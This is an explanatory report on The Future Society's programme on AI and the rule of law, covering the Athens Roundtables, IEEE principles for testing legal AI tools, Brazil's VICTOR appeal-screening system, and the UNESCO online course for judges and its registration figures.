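# The Future Society's work on AI, judges and the rule of law

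## What The Future Society set out to do for judges and courts

The Future Society is an independent nonprofit, based in the United States and Europe, that works on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the laws, technical standards, international principles and company policies that shape how people build and use AI. Nicolas Miailhe started it at the Harvard Kennedy School in 2014. In 2019 it began a programme on AI and the rule of law for judges, prosecutors, lawyers and court staff. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, calls these people "judicial operators". The Future Society worked through a yearly conference, the Athens Roundtable, and later through a free online course made with UNESCO. It also pressed for shared tests of the AI tools that lawyers and courts use.

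*The Future Society*, the organisation's profile on Idealist, gives its mission as aligning AI "through better governance". In practice, the organisation has looked for places where a policy exists on paper but no institution can carry it out, and courts are an obvious place to look. An OECD speaker biography, *Nicolas Miailhe*, lists AI and the rule of law as one of the organisation's three areas of work by 2022, alongside the global governance of AI and the responsible use of AI for development.

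### The people behind the programme

Miailhe worked on industrial cooperation and technology transfer in the technology industry for 15 years before going to Harvard. He told Katherine Mac Donald (2023), in *Interview with Nicolas Miailhe*, that he was worried because AI was advancing while the rules and institutions around it, especially the international ones, barely existed. Some biographies call him the founder of The Future Society and others a co-founder. He was its chief executive until December 2023, according to the Foresight Institute's *Nicolas Miailhe*, and now runs PRISM Eval, a Paris company that evaluates the most capable AI models.

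Nicolas Economou was co-founder and chief executive of H5, a legal technology company. The Stavros Niarchos Foundation, in *Nicolas Economou*, calls him a pioneer both in applying AI to the law and in arguing for norms to govern it. He led The Future Society's Law and Society Initiative and coordinated the Athens Roundtable. He also chaired the law committee of an AI ethics initiative at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and sat on the advisory board of STOA, the European Parliament's panel on the future of science and technology. IEEE and STOA both became partners of the Roundtable. His position was awkward in one respect, because he ran a legal technology company while helping to set the terms on which courts would trust such technology.

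Before joining The Future Society, Niki Iliadis led the delivery of the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI in the UK Parliament, as FAS's *Niki Iliadis* records. All-party groups are informal groups of members from different parties who share an interest, and they have no power to make law. This one gathered evidence on the economic, social and ethical effects of AI and used it to inform national policy. The job resembled what the programme would attempt for judges, which was to give usable knowledge about AI to non-specialists who must make decisions about it. By late 2022 Iliadis was The Future Society's director for AI and the rule of law. She now leads its work on international AI governance, including the Roundtable, according to The Future Society's *Niki Iliadis*.

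### AI in courts and law over AI

The rule of law is the principle that everyone, including the state, answers to public laws that are equally enforced and independently judged. The programme addressed two ways AI affects it. Courts and lawyers use AI in their own work, for example to search case law or to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Miailhe called this "AI for the Rule of Law". Courts also have to apply the law to everyone else's AI, which Miailhe called "the Rule of Law for AI".

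Brazil's Supreme Court uses an AI system called VICTOR to help screen appeals. Isabela Ferrari, a federal judge in Brazil, described it in December 2021 at a session of the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting on internet policy. In the session's transcript, *AI and the Rule of Law in the Digital Ecosystem* (2021), she puts the national caseload at around 80 million lawsuits, or one for every 2.6 inhabitants. About 60,000 appeals a year go to the Supreme Court, which takes only those that matter to society beyond the parties themselves. Staff used to check each appeal against that requirement by hand. VICTOR, trained on the court's earlier decisions, now reads the files, tags the important documents and suggests whether the appeal qualifies. A civil servant then accepts or rejects the suggestion. The check took a person 44 minutes, much of it spent finding the right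 papers in the file, and takes VICTOR about five seconds.

Those figures measure speed, and a court also needs to know how often the suggestion is right. Ferrari, who favours such tools in a country where a case can last 30 years, had two other complaints. Nobody told the parties that VICTOR had handled their appeal, so they could not object to it. And the civil servant at the end of the line was a weaker safeguard than it sounded, because people tend to go along with a machine's suggestion in the belief that it is scientific. (Researchers call this automation bias.)

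One example of law over AI is a case in which a driverless car injures a pedestrian. At the same session, Benes Aldana, president of the National Judicial College, which trains judges in the United States, listed who might be to blame: the owner, the manufacturer, the software developers, and the various people who supplied data to the system that made the decision. A judge has to work out which of them caused the injury, even though no person made the choice that immediately led to it. Aldana expected similar problems in medicine, where a faulty AI diagnosis could lead to a malpractice claim.

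The judge's role differs between the two. In the car case, the court decides a dispute between others, and each side has strong reason to explain the technology in its own favour. With VICTOR, the court itself uses the AI, and the fairness of its own procedure is in question. A judge who knows liability law well may still not know what to ask about a tool the court's staff rely on. Some problems fall into both categories. A convincing fake video, another of Aldana's examples, is made with somebody else's AI, but once a party offers it as evidence, it also affects how the court finds facts.

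### The first two Athens Roundtables

The programme's first public event took place from 20 to 22 September 2019 at a seaside resort in Lagonissi, near Athens, under the auspices of the Greek president, Prokopios Pavlopoulos. More than 80 people attended from law firms, government, business and other fields. Bloomberg Law's *Trustworthiness of AI in Law Debated at International Roundtable* (2019) reports that they debated how to make sure that AI tools work as intended and that the people who install and operate them are competent. The Future Society's later work on courts addresses both issues, through tests for the tools and training for the people who use them.

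The agenda, *Artificial Intelligence and the Rule of Law* (Council of Europe, 2019), began with an hour on how courts and lawyers were already using AI, followed by two hours on principles. Participants first heard about the general AI principles of the European Union, the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies) and IEEE. They then compared two sets written with the law in mind, one from IEEE and one from CEPEJ, the Council of Europe body that works on the efficiency of courts.

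The next part, "From Principles to Practice", took about five and a half hours over both days. The participants split into three groups. One discussed evidence, meaning how anyone could show that a court or a law firm was following the principles, and whether certificates or standards would help. Another discussed policy, and the third education. Each group had 15 minutes to report back and an hour of general discussion. The division was still in use two years later, when Miailhe named the Roundtable's pillars as policies, competence and standards. In their programme for the 2022 conference, the organisers promised "better policies", "greater capacities" and "stronger evidence" (The Athens Roundtable, 2022).

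Of the backers, the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton hosted the opening dinner, and Microsoft co-hosted the second evening's dinner with The Future Society. Two staff members of the Jain Family Institute (JFI), a research organisation, attended at The Future Society's invitation. JFI's *AI and the rule of law* describes discussions of where the competing ethical principles agreed and of the need to educate people in the legal system about AI. Afterwards, the institute planned to create teaching materials for judges, practising lawyers and law students.

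On the morning after the Roundtable closed, the Council of Europe's experts at CEPEJ held a more technical internal meeting at the same resort, on certifying AI tools for use in courts (CEPEJ, 2019). IEEE was also due to take part, according to the Council of Europe's *Artificial intelligence in justice systems*. So The Future Society was joining a conversation that others had already started, and its contribution in 2019 was largely to bring the participants together.

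A smaller discussion followed in 2020, after the European Commission published its white paper on AI that February. The lawyers who write the blog Technology's Legal Edge hosted it with H5, IEEE and The Future Society, according to their post *In Europe, deployment of AI will be regulated. But how?*.

The second Roundtable, on 16 and 17 November 2020, drew more than 700 people, up from 80 at the first. The pandemic had moved it online, with New York as its base, and STOA and UNESCO were among the co-hosts. Online events are easy to join, so the increase shows wider reach and not much else. In *Digital revolution and legal evolution*, an account for STOA's readers, Mihalis Kritikos (2021) reports that the speakers agreed it is unacceptable to support or make legal decisions that directly affect people with a "black box" algorithm that may have learned from biased data and for which nobody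 is clearly accountable. Several sessions called for training and education in how algorithms work. Eva Kaili, the Greek member of the European Parliament who chaired STOA, wanted a European legal framework for AI modelled on the EU's data protection law, and agreed metrics for ethical AI.

The lasting result of the 2020 Roundtable was UNESCO's involvement. Prateek Sibal, who led UNESCO's AI project, later said that the idea of moving into AI came up there and led to work on the online course. UNESCO brought an audience that The Future Society could hardly have reached by itself. It had by then spent years training about 23,000 judges and other judicial operators on freedom of expression, access to information and the safety of journalists.

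Sources disagree about who founded the Roundtable. All of them name The Future Society and ELONtech, the European Law Observatory on New Technologies, a group of researchers and professionals in law and technology. Kritikos adds a third founder, IEEE's standards association (IEEE SA), and so does *Athens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and the Rule of Law* (2020), from the lawyers' association AEA-EAL. Their wording is so similar that both may have copied it from the same announcement. By the third conference, in December 2021, STOA (2021) was naming only the other two, although Kritikos had named all three when writing for STOA eleven months earlier. The organisers' 2022 programme also lists two founders. The Council of Europe (2021) lists IEEE SA among the co-hosts of the 2021 edition. IEEE SA may have helped to launch the Roundtable and then taken a smaller part, but none of these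 accounts explains the change.

### Miailhe's case for training judges

Miailhe explained the reasoning behind the programme at the December 2021 session where Ferrari and Aldana spoke. It starts from the view that societies govern AI through three kinds of rules. Companies set some themselves, through board decisions, compliance checks and requirements for suppliers. Others are "soft", such as technical standards, which guide behaviour without having the force of law. The rest are hard law. Miailhe called the mixture a "cocktail" and thought AI needed all of it.

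Each layer leads to disputes. Suppose a hospital's purchasing rules require a bias check before it buys a diagnostic system, but nobody runs the check and the system misses a patient's cancer. The patient sues, and the judge must decide how much legal weight to give the neglected rule, which was only a company practice. Miailhe argued that the results of all three kinds of regulation largely "fall on the table of the judges", whether or not the judges are ready for them.

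He concluded from this that judges need more than a general acquaintance with AI. They should start with a common understanding of the subject and move on to what he called training, meaning the ability to use the tools and deal with algorithms in actual criminal and civil cases. He also spoke of a gap between principles and practice, which Ferrari's remarks illustrate from a judge's perspective. Beyond saying that AI should be transparent, a judge with working knowledge can ask the developer why the system uses a neural network, whose reasoning is hard to follow, when a decision tree, whose steps a person can read, might have done the job.

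Miailhe said judges should know which matters belong to a regulator or an administrative body rather than a court. He also said good standards for purchasing and compliance would keep some cases out of court and make others easier to decide. But such rules take years to develop. By his count, the EU's data protection law took seven years to write and two more to come into force. Disputes would reach the courts sooner than that, so for some years judges would be deciding cases about AI with few settled rules.

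The argument that judges need technical skill is stronger for AI used in courts than for cases about AI. Judges decide cases about surgery and bridge-building without training in either, because the parties bring expert witnesses and each side challenges the other's. A case about a driverless car can work the same way, so the judge may need only enough knowledge to follow the experts. But if the parties do not know that a court is using a tool like VICTOR, they cannot challenge it. The court then has to scrutinise the tool on its own, which looks hard to do without some technical skill.

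Nobody at the session pressed Miailhe on this. According to the Internet Governance Forum's report of the meeting (2021), the speakers built on one another's views "without any clear point of disagreement". That is unsurprising, since The Future Society, UNESCO and Aldana's college were partners in the online course and the session closed with an invitation to sign up for it. The session is good evidence of what the partners wanted to do, but weaker evidence that judges needed it.

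By 2023 Miailhe had added a political reason for training judges. He welcomed the European Commission's growing expertise in auditing algorithms, but told Mac Donald that a centre of such expertise might not serve small villages in rural Italy or Greece and could draw power away from them. If only the executive understands AI, judges, members of parliament and local councils are poorly placed to check the executive. On this view, training judges also helps keep the branches of government in balance.

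### Main outputs by date

- September 2019: first Athens Roundtable, Lagonissi
- November 2020: second Roundtable, online
- June 2021: first manifesto, the Transatlantic Reflection Group's *In Defense of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (2021)
- December 2021: third Roundtable, online
- March 2022: online course, "AI and the Rule of Law"
- 2022: second manifesto, *A Manifesto on Enforcing Law in the Age of "Artificial Intelligence"*
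- December 2022: fourth Roundtable, Brussels and online
- November and December 2023: fifth Roundtable, Washington, D.C.
- 2024: sixth Roundtable
- December 2025: seventh Roundtable, London

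## How to decide whether a court can rely on an AI tool

Participants at the first Athens Roundtable in 2019 compared two sets of principles for AI in the law. A judge can use one set, from IEEE's law committee, to test a particular tool. IEEE published these principles that year in *Ethically Aligned Design*, a treatise on the ethics of AI. Economou chaired the committee and also led The Future Society's Law and Society Initiative.

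Economou's company, H5, sold AI for electronic discovery, the search of large document collections for material that a party must disclose in a lawsuit. The committee's chapter uses electronic discovery as its model for testing legal AI, so Economou, who chaired the committee, had a commercial interest in that model.

The committee asked how far society should let machines make legal decisions that affect people. Economou explained in *Principles for the Trustworthy Adoption of AI in Legal Systems* (2019) that its answer was "informed trust", meaning trust based on evidence, which may also justify distrust.

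### The four principles

The first principle is effectiveness. A court should adopt a tool only on "sound empirical evidence" that it is fit for its purpose. IEEE reads "purpose" broadly and gives the example of a herbicide, which has to kill weeds without harming other plants or the person spraying it. So a judge should ask for measurements of how well the tool performs the court's intended task on data like the court's own, and for evidence about side effects such as bias.

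Two kinds of study can supply that result. A benchmark tests several tools on the same task to find out whether they can do it. In a validation, people check a random sample of one tool's work on a particular job to find out whether it worked there. A benchmark score alone therefore does not show that a tool was effective in the present case. Sometimes there is no agreement on what to measure, as IEEE found in 2019 for tools that support sentencing.

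Competence concerns the people using the tool. Its makers must specify the skills and knowledge it requires, and its operators must have them. A judge should ask for the maker's written instructions, including when to override the tool, and for proof that the operators have had the required training. Economou and Eileen Lach, IEEE's former general counsel, complained in a Bloomberg Law column that judges, lawyers and police officers decide for themselves whether they are fit to use AI, although surgeons may not do the same with a scalpel.

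IEEE's example of failure is Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare photographs of every member of the US Congress with 25,000 police booking photos, and it wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the similarity threshold at 80%, when police should use 99% or more. IEEE concluded that a police force that used the 80% setting would usually be using the tool incompetently, but it also faulted Amazon for not stating the right setting prominently.

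Accountability requires everyone involved, from the designers to the people who validate the results, to keep clear lines of responsibility and to answer questions. The evidence consists mostly of a contract that states who is responsible for which errors, a record of where the components came from, and documents on the tests and decisions. Accountability fails when so many people have contributed to an opaque system that each can blame another. If a flawed risk score lengthens a prison sentence, the fault may lie with the designer, whoever chose the data, the prosecutors who presented the score, or the judge who did not know what to ask.

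A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, partly because Compas, a privately owned tool, had given him a high risk score. The defence could not see the code. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held unanimously that Loomis had received due process, because the defence knew the inputs and the output and had access to studies of the tool's accuracy. Loomis also objected that Compas took gender into account. The court answered that he had not shown that the score or the sentence relied on gender. IEEE points out that this is hard to show about a tool that one cannot examine.

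The last principle, transparency, means giving people with a stake in the result the information appropriate to them; IEEE does not want everything published. It offers a grid with types of information, such as the origin of the training data or test results, on one axis and the groups who might see them on the other. Almost every cell contains a question mark, so a judge has to fill in the grid for the tool at hand. At a minimum, IEEE wants governments to ensure that people learn when AI has played a role in their case and can appeal to a competent human.

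Transparency can fail because a seller claims that everything is a trade secret, or because the court receives a lot of material that doesn't answer its questions. IEEE observes that knowing how a company manufactures a drug does not tell a doctor whether the drug works. Likewise, seeing an AI tool's source code does not tell a court whether the tool works.

The chapter is not quite consistent about whether all the principles are needed. It calls them "individually necessary and collectively sufficient", but also says that where good measurements exist, the other principles "may not be necessary to establish trust". That exception suits a search through company emails much better than it suits criminal courts, where a defendant has a claim to know about a tool and to contest it even if it works.

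### An invented example from electronic discovery

A seller can make a mediocre search tool look excellent by choosing the measure. Suppose that a company holds 100,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant to a lawsuit. A tool returns 1,200 documents, and 800 of those are relevant. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Returned | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
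| Not returned | 200 | 98,600 | 98,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of relevant documents that the tool found (800 out of 1,000, or 80%). Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant (800 out of 1,200, or 67%). Accuracy is the share of all documents that the tool classified correctly (800 plus 98,600 out of 100,000, or 99.4%).

So a seller could truthfully call the tool "99.4% accurate" even though it misses one relevant document in five. Accuracy is nearly useless here because almost all the documents are irrelevant, so a tool that returned nothing would still be 99% accurate.

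In a real lawsuit nobody knows that there are 1,000 relevant documents, so somebody has to estimate recall by sampling the documents the tool left out. A reviewer who reads a random 1,000 of those 98,800 should expect to find about two relevant ones. Finding one would suggest that the tool missed 99 documents and had a recall of 89%. Finding four would suggest 395 missed documents and a recall of 67%. About one sample in eight would contain no relevant documents, and a careless operator might then report that the tool had missed nothing. IEEE warns that an operator weak in statistics may overestimate the tool and stop looking for facts too early.

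### Open benchmarks and the TREC Legal Track

At the Internet Governance Forum in 2021, Miailhe used electronic discovery to argue for open benchmarks. He gave the example of a large corporation in a dispute with a small enterprise. If the two sides negotiate over how to search the corporation's files, the corporation can afford a sophisticated tool and experts to defend it, while the small enterprise has no cheap way to check the seller's claims about it. Miailhe feared that the stronger party would "weaponize" AI in this way. He complained that companies were making claims about their tools without objective support, and he wanted open-source test protocols that a judge could use to help the parties reach a fair agreement.

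The argument is right that a public score would save the small enterprise from having to test the tool from scratch. But the score would show only that the tool can find documents, while the dispute is about whether it found them in these files. To check that, someone still has to sample the documents the tool left out, and the judge may need to order the corporation to do so and disclose the result.

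A benchmark of this kind had existed before. From 2006 to 2011 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a Legal Track at its Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups and companies tested their search methods on shared tasks. Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues (2009) describe that year's main exercise in *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*. The organisers invented a securities fraud lawsuit and used 569,034 emails from Enron, the failed energy company, or 847,791 documents counting attachments separately. Participants searched them for material matching seven requests, which ranged from evidence that people had shredded documents to talk of fantasy football.

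For each request, a lawyer played the senior attorney in charge and decided what counted as relevant. Each of the 11 teams, eight of them commercial, could use up to 10 hours of that lawyer's time per request it took on, and then had to sort the whole collection into relevant and not relevant. Reviewers judged samples of the documents the teams had returned and of those every team had rejected. Because reviewers make mistakes, a team could appeal to the lawyer. The organisers then estimated recall, precision and F1, which combines recall and precision into a single figure and falls sharply if either is low. In the invented example above, F1 would be 73%.

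According to IEEE, some systems reached about 80% on both recall and precision over the years the track ran. Maura Grossman, one of the lawyers from the 2009 exercise, and Gordon Cormack then found in a follow-up study that two automated systems had outperformed human reviewers. Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck drew on that study in a 2012 case when he approved the use of AI in discovery. This is the best precedent for what Miailhe wanted, because the court had a public measurement, which is better evidence than a seller's claims.

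H5 also had close ties to the track. It entered a team in 2009, and its employee Bruce Hedin was one of the four coordinators listed in NIST's *Overview*. Hedin took no part in the team's work, and the team communicated with him about TREC only through channels open to every participant. Those were reasonable precautions, and the methods were public. Still, judges should know that some of the people who praise electronic discovery as the great success of legal AI testing have sold it.

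The scores are out of date because they come from tests of search methods used more than a decade ago. Recall and precision also do not show whether a tool that summarises a judgment has left out the decisive argument.

In the programme for its December 2022 conference, the Athens Roundtable listed "an ongoing program for interoperable AI benchmarks" among its practical projects and promised benchmark frameworks that others could adopt. A panel moderated by Lach, with Elham Tabassi of NIST, was to discuss what had helped and hindered such work. The benchmarking program does not seem to have published a benchmark for courts or announced that it had closed. By December 2025 the conference had a broader theme, and The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026) describes 140 leaders and experts meeting in London to move "From Shared Concerns to Joint Action" on AI.

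Litig, a group that promotes innovation in the legal industry, is working with law firms, suppliers, regulators and universities to develop an open-source framework for evaluating legal AI tools. The framework is mainly for the legal industry, so a court that used it would have to check that the tasks it covers resemble the court's own.

### VICTOR and the Brazilian Supreme Court

Ferrari's 2021 description of VICTOR, the Brazilian tool that sorts appeals, leaves much of the IEEE test unanswered. Cutting 44 minutes of staff work to five seconds on some 60,000 appeals a year would save almost 44,000 hours. But Ferrari gave no error rate, and the two possible errors have very different consequences. If VICTOR passes an appeal that does not qualify, somebody wastes time on it. If it wrongly marks an appeal as covered by an earlier ruling, a party may lose the chance of a hearing, because the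 court sends such appeals back to the lower courts (Barroso and Mello, 2025, *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário*).

The figure to ask for is therefore recall, the share of appeals deserving a hearing that VICTOR identifies. The court could measure this by having staff decide a random sample of appeals without seeing VICTOR's suggestions, then comparing their decisions with those suggestions.

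The weak point on competence is automation bias among the civil servants who review VICTOR's suggestions. Ferrari called it "algorithmic bias", but that term normally means systematic unfairness in a system's outputs, which the online course covers in its own module. The two need different remedies, because better training data may make VICTOR's suggestions fairer but will not make civil servants review them more carefully.

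With the important documents already tagged, even a careful reviewer would work faster than before. But properly reconsidering each appeal would take far more than five seconds, so the closer the court gets to the advertised saving, the less checking its staff can be doing. A court could measure this problem by adding some deliberately wrong suggestions to the queue and counting how many the staff catch.

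Responsibility is somewhat clearer than it was in 2021. In September 2024 a panel of Brazil's Supreme Court accepted that the country's courts may use AI, with judges and staff personally responsible for the decisions issued in their names. Transparency has improved less since Ferrari complained that nobody told the parties about VICTOR. In a master's dissertation on the system, Coelho recommended that the court publish detailed reports on how VICTOR works.

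In 2025 the National Council of Justice, which makes policy for Brazil's courts, issued new rules on AI. Barroso and Mello write that courts must automatically log their use of AI for statistics, monitoring and audit, but may choose whether to mention it in a decision. A losing party may therefore never learn that AI was used, although an auditor can find out. To counter automation bias, the rules require continuing training and human supervision, though Ferrari had called a human in the loop an insufficient safeguard. The council has no authority over the Supreme Court, but Barroso and Mello write that the court has adopted similar standards.

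By 2025 the court had at least four AI tools of its own. VICTOR dates from 2018. RAFA, from 2022, classifies cases by the United Nations' development goals, and VitórIA, from 2023, groups similar cases so the court can handle them together. MARIA, from December 2024, is the court's first generative tool, meaning it writes new text. It produces reports and summaries, including summaries of each justice's position, according to MercoPress' *Brazil's STF launches AI writing tool* (2024).

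MARIA can also draft decisions, but Luís Roberto Barroso, the court's president at the time, did not release that function. In his article with Mello, he explains that the idea was not yet mature and lacked a rigorous code of ethics, but adds that its use will some day be inevitable. Barroso is describing tools from his own presidency and gives no error rates for them. Testing MARIA's summaries for errors would mean having people compare a sample of them with the full texts.

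### Whether testing is enough

Some legal scholars think a tool could pass every test of quality and still damage the law. In *Introductory Address*, Mireille Hildebrandt (2023) distinguishes systems whose output itself has legal force, which Hildebrandt thinks have no future in constitutional democracies, from those that only help a human decide. That help can still change the law through automation bias, the choice of which cases to handle first, or everyone's growing dependence on patterns from past data. Courts adopt the tools for efficiency, then give priority to "what is countable over what counts" as efficiency starts to shape what they think law is for.

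This rests on Hildebrandt's view that the rule of law requires a gap between a rule and its application, in which an independent judge decides what the rule means and a party can contest that decision. Deciding what a rule means takes judgement, which Hildebrandt thinks cannot be reduced to calculation. If objections slow down an automated process, there will be pressure to reduce their number.

VICTOR shows why this point matters in practice. Ideas about which appeals matter to society change, but VICTOR was trained on the court's earlier decisions. Suppose an appeal involves a new sort of harm, and VICTOR matches it to old cases that the court turned away. A test that compares VICTOR's results with earlier decisions will count the rejection as correct. The more closely VICTOR reproduces past decisions, the higher it scores, and the harder it becomes for the court to change its mind.

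IEEE partly answers this objection, because its idea of effectiveness includes side effects, and a frozen legal standard would be one. But nobody has a way to measure it. Hildebrandt's concessions offer a better reply. Hildebrandt does not want courts to give up computation, and expects people to need it for their own protection, for instance to uncover hidden discrimination. Hildebrandt also wants lawyers and developers to check a tool's claimed functions against those they can substantiate, which is much the same as asking for evidence of effectiveness. So testing remains necessary even if the objection is right. Refusing the tool also affects the law, since it can leave long delays in place, and Ferrari called justice that takes decades "not justice at all".

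The objection matters more for some tasks than others. In the TREC exercise, a lawyer decided what was relevant to each request and the software only had to find it, so a good score was nearly enough to show that the tool worked. VICTOR's task involves a legal standard that the court is supposed to keep developing, so a good score is not enough. The court could also tell the parties that VICTOR has sorted their appeal and let them argue to a person that the case is new. It could keep sending a random share of appeals to staff who have not seen VICTOR's suggestion, so that it can continue testing the tool against human decisions.

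## How the online course for judges was built, run and measured

The case for the online course rested partly on a UNESCO survey that asked 1,265 judicial operators in 100 countries what they wanted to learn. IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, reported that 85% were interested in how AI works and how courts, litigants, investigators and police use it.

The respondents were not a random sample of the world's judges. Stankovich, Feldfeber and colleagues (2023) write in *Global Toolkit on AI and the Rule of Law for the Judiciary*, a training manual for UNESCO, that the survey involved alumni of UNESCO's Judges' Initiative, which had already trained about 23,000 people. People who have taken one UNESCO course and then answer a survey about another are probably keener on training than their colleagues. If UNESCO invited all the alumni, only about one in 18 replied, and the 1,075 or so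 who expressed interest were less than 5% of the alumni.

A sample like this can show that a free course would attract students, but not that 85% of judges want to learn about AI. It is also weak evidence that judges need the training, since a judge who is curious about AI may already know a fair amount about it.

The date of the survey is uncertain too. The toolkit's summary puts it in 2022, while the foreword says that the course followed the survey. The foreword's order seems more likely, because the partners had settled on six modules by December 2021 and a survey from 2022 would have come too late to shape them.

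In a separate survey of AI needs in Africa, 90% of the 32 countries asked UNESCO for help training their judiciaries. That result doesn't depend on which judges chose to reply, although a government loses little by asking for training.

### Partners and money

UNESCO and The Future Society developed the course after the 2020 Athens Roundtable with support from three other organisations, according to atingi, a learning platform that now carries a version of it. One of the three, the National Judicial College, hosted the course and took registrations. The other two were IEEE's standards association, whose exact contribution is unclear, and Cetic.br, a Brazilian research centre that studies how societies use digital technology.

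Cetic.br was interested in measuring the use of AI in courts. Ana Laura Martinez, its coordinator for technical cooperation, told the Internet Governance Forum in 2021 that AI in courts is hard to count because it is often built into other software, where nobody notices it. Martinez wanted internationally comparable data, including on whether courts were using AI ethically, and hoped the course would help put the issue on the agenda.

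Funding for the course came from the Open Society Foundations, the grant-making network founded by George Soros, and from a UNESCO fund for freedom of expression and the safety of journalists. The UNESCO money helps explain why a course about AI in courts covers freedom of expression.

According to Bar and Bench's *UNESCO announces open registration for new online course on AI*, the course had 21 speakers from 14 countries. They included sitting judges from supreme courts and human rights courts, as well as lawyers and technologists. A subject expert led each module, with one to three guests.

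### The six modules

The first module explains why AI matters to justice systems, with material on access to justice in Africa and the problems people had reaching courts during the pandemic. The second covers how courts adopt AI. It compares the hoped-for gains in cost and service with the risks, introduces ways to assess those risks, and uses cases from police investigations and legal proceedings.

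The third module covers online courts. The European Commission's *UNESCO Massive Open Online Course*, a catalogue entry for legal professionals, lists the module's two case studies as British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal and China's smart courts. The Canadian tribunal handles small claims and similar disputes online, and its software mainly guides people through their options before a human member decides anything. China's programme is much broader and brings AI into judges' own work. A judge who studies both should see that "online court" can mean a more convenient way to file a claim or a change in how judges reach decisions, and that the second needs far more scrutiny.

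The fourth module covers the sources of algorithmic bias and its effects on judicial decisions and inequality. Automation bias does not appear in the published outline, though a lecturer may well have raised it. Leaving it out would be odd, because courts usually defend tools like Brazil's VICTOR by pointing out that a person checks the suggestions.

The fifth module is about human rights, mainly freedom of expression, privacy and equality. The last module covers ethical principles for AI and how people in the justice system can apply them.

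### Why driverless cars fall outside the course

UNESCO's leaflet for the course says the course does not cover AI's effect on substantive law, the rules that set people's rights and duties, such as who must pay for an injury. The leaflet calls this "an important topic on its own" but doesn't explain why it was left out. One likely reason is that liability rules differ between countries, whereas UNESCO could teach the same international human rights standards to everyone.

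The choice left significant gaps in the course. When the moderator at the 2021 forum asked Benes Aldana, the college's president, for two critical challenges that AI posed for judges, he named algorithmic bias and liability for injuries caused by driverless cars. The course has a module on the first but excludes the second. It also excludes medical malpractice and another question Aldana raised, how defamation law applies to AI-generated speech.

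Miailhe's argument for training judges also doesn't quite fit the course. For instance, whether a hospital is liable for ignoring its own rule on bias checks is mostly a question of substantive law. The course prepares judges for the parts of such a dispute that involve discrimination or privacy, and leaves the rest to national law schools and judicial colleges.

If the partners had time for only one of the two subjects, choosing the courts' own tools is defensible, because judges cannot count on the parties' experts there. Liability appears again later, in a sample training agenda in the toolkit by Stankovich and colleagues, which sets aside part of a session for harm done by AI systems.

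### From six weeks to six short courses

The partners launched the course on 6 December 2021 at the third Athens Roundtable, and teaching began on 14 March 2022. The course ran for six weeks in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Arabic and Portuguese, then stayed online for people to take at their own pace. Students watched lectures, read summaries and case studies, and took short assessments. Those who completed all six modules received a certificate.

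Miailhe called the course "the first step" towards the practical training he wanted for judges. Lectures and short assessments can teach a judge what algorithmic bias is but offer little practice in questioning a seller or finding a tool's mistakes.

The later version on atingi, which Germany's development agency runs, divides the material into six self-paced courses. The introduction and the course on algorithmic bias each take 45 to 60 minutes, so if the other four are similar, the whole series takes four and a half to six hours. Each of those two courses ends with a quiz, and according to atingi, anyone who passes gets a certificate for that course alone. This suits busy judges, who can take only the courses they need. It also makes certificates harder to interpret, because one from atingi may represent less than an hour's work, while the original covered all six modules.

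### Who registered and who finished

Almost all the published figures for this course are about registration, which doesn't show whether judges finished the course, learned much from it or did anything differently in court.

By late 2022 more than 4,400 people from over 140 countries had registered. The organisers call them "judicial operators" in one passage of their proposal for a session at that year's Internet Governance Forum and "individuals" in another. The Future Society calls them "participants" in its announcement of the end of the pilot phase. Some of them may never have worked in a court, because the course was also open to policymakers, academics, social workers and people from non-profits.

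UNESCO's later figures are higher, but the sources don't define what they count. The European Commission's *United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)*, a page about UNESCO's training for legal professionals, gives a total of over 5,900 judicial operators "reached" in 142 countries. Tawfik Jelassi, a senior UNESCO official, told a meeting in May 2024 that close to 6,000 judges, prosecutors and other judicial operators "took part", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary* (2024). Both figures probably count registrations, since they fit so well with the earlier total. If so, about three-quarters of those people had signed up by late 2022.

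Neither UNESCO nor The Future Society appears to have published a completion rate, the share of participants who were judges, or an evaluation of the course. The first two should be easy to supply, since whoever issued the certificates could count them and a registration form could ask for each person's job. The organisers of the 2022 session hoped to encourage more people to complete the six modules, which suggests that a fair number had not.

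Another UN body, the training and research institute UNITAR, does publish such figures. It reported a completion-certificate rate of 47% for 2019 and 24% for 2020. At those rates, 4,400 registrations would have produced between 1,060 and 2,070 certificates. Free courses that anyone can join often do worse. A low rate would mean that far fewer than 4,400 people finished the course, but it would not prove that the course was bad, since people also drop out because of their workload or a poor connection.

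The share of judges could also be small. When a university in Colombia ran an AI course only for the country's court employees, judges and magistrates made up less than a third of those who answered the entry survey. The rest were other court staff, who also need training and may well use AI more than the judges do, but a count of 4,400 "judicial operators" does not mean 4,400 judges.

### What UNESCO knows about changes in court

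The short assessments could have produced some evidence of learning, but only if the organisers asked similar questions at the start and compared each person's two scores. A final score alone would not show learning, because a judge who already knew the answers would also pass.

UNESCO has set itself a much more demanding standard for evaluating training than a quiz. In a footnote, Stankovich and colleagues write that an evaluation should consider any improvement in respect for human rights that can plausibly be attributed to the training, whether in the person, the organisation or the wider society. They also warn that knowing the standards may not be enough to change what people do, and that skills may need practice after a course ends.

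The Judges' Initiative as a whole has struggled to meet that standard. The Communication Initiative's *10 Years of UNESCO's Judges' Initiative* summarises UNESCO's report on the programme's first ten years, which gives participants' own accounts of what they had learned and how it had helped them at work. In the report, UNESCO acknowledges that it needs better partnerships for monitoring outcomes, particularly for tracking judges' decisions. UNESCO had counted 35,000 trained people but could not yet say much about their later decisions, and the AI course had the same problem.

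### A before-and-after study in Colombia

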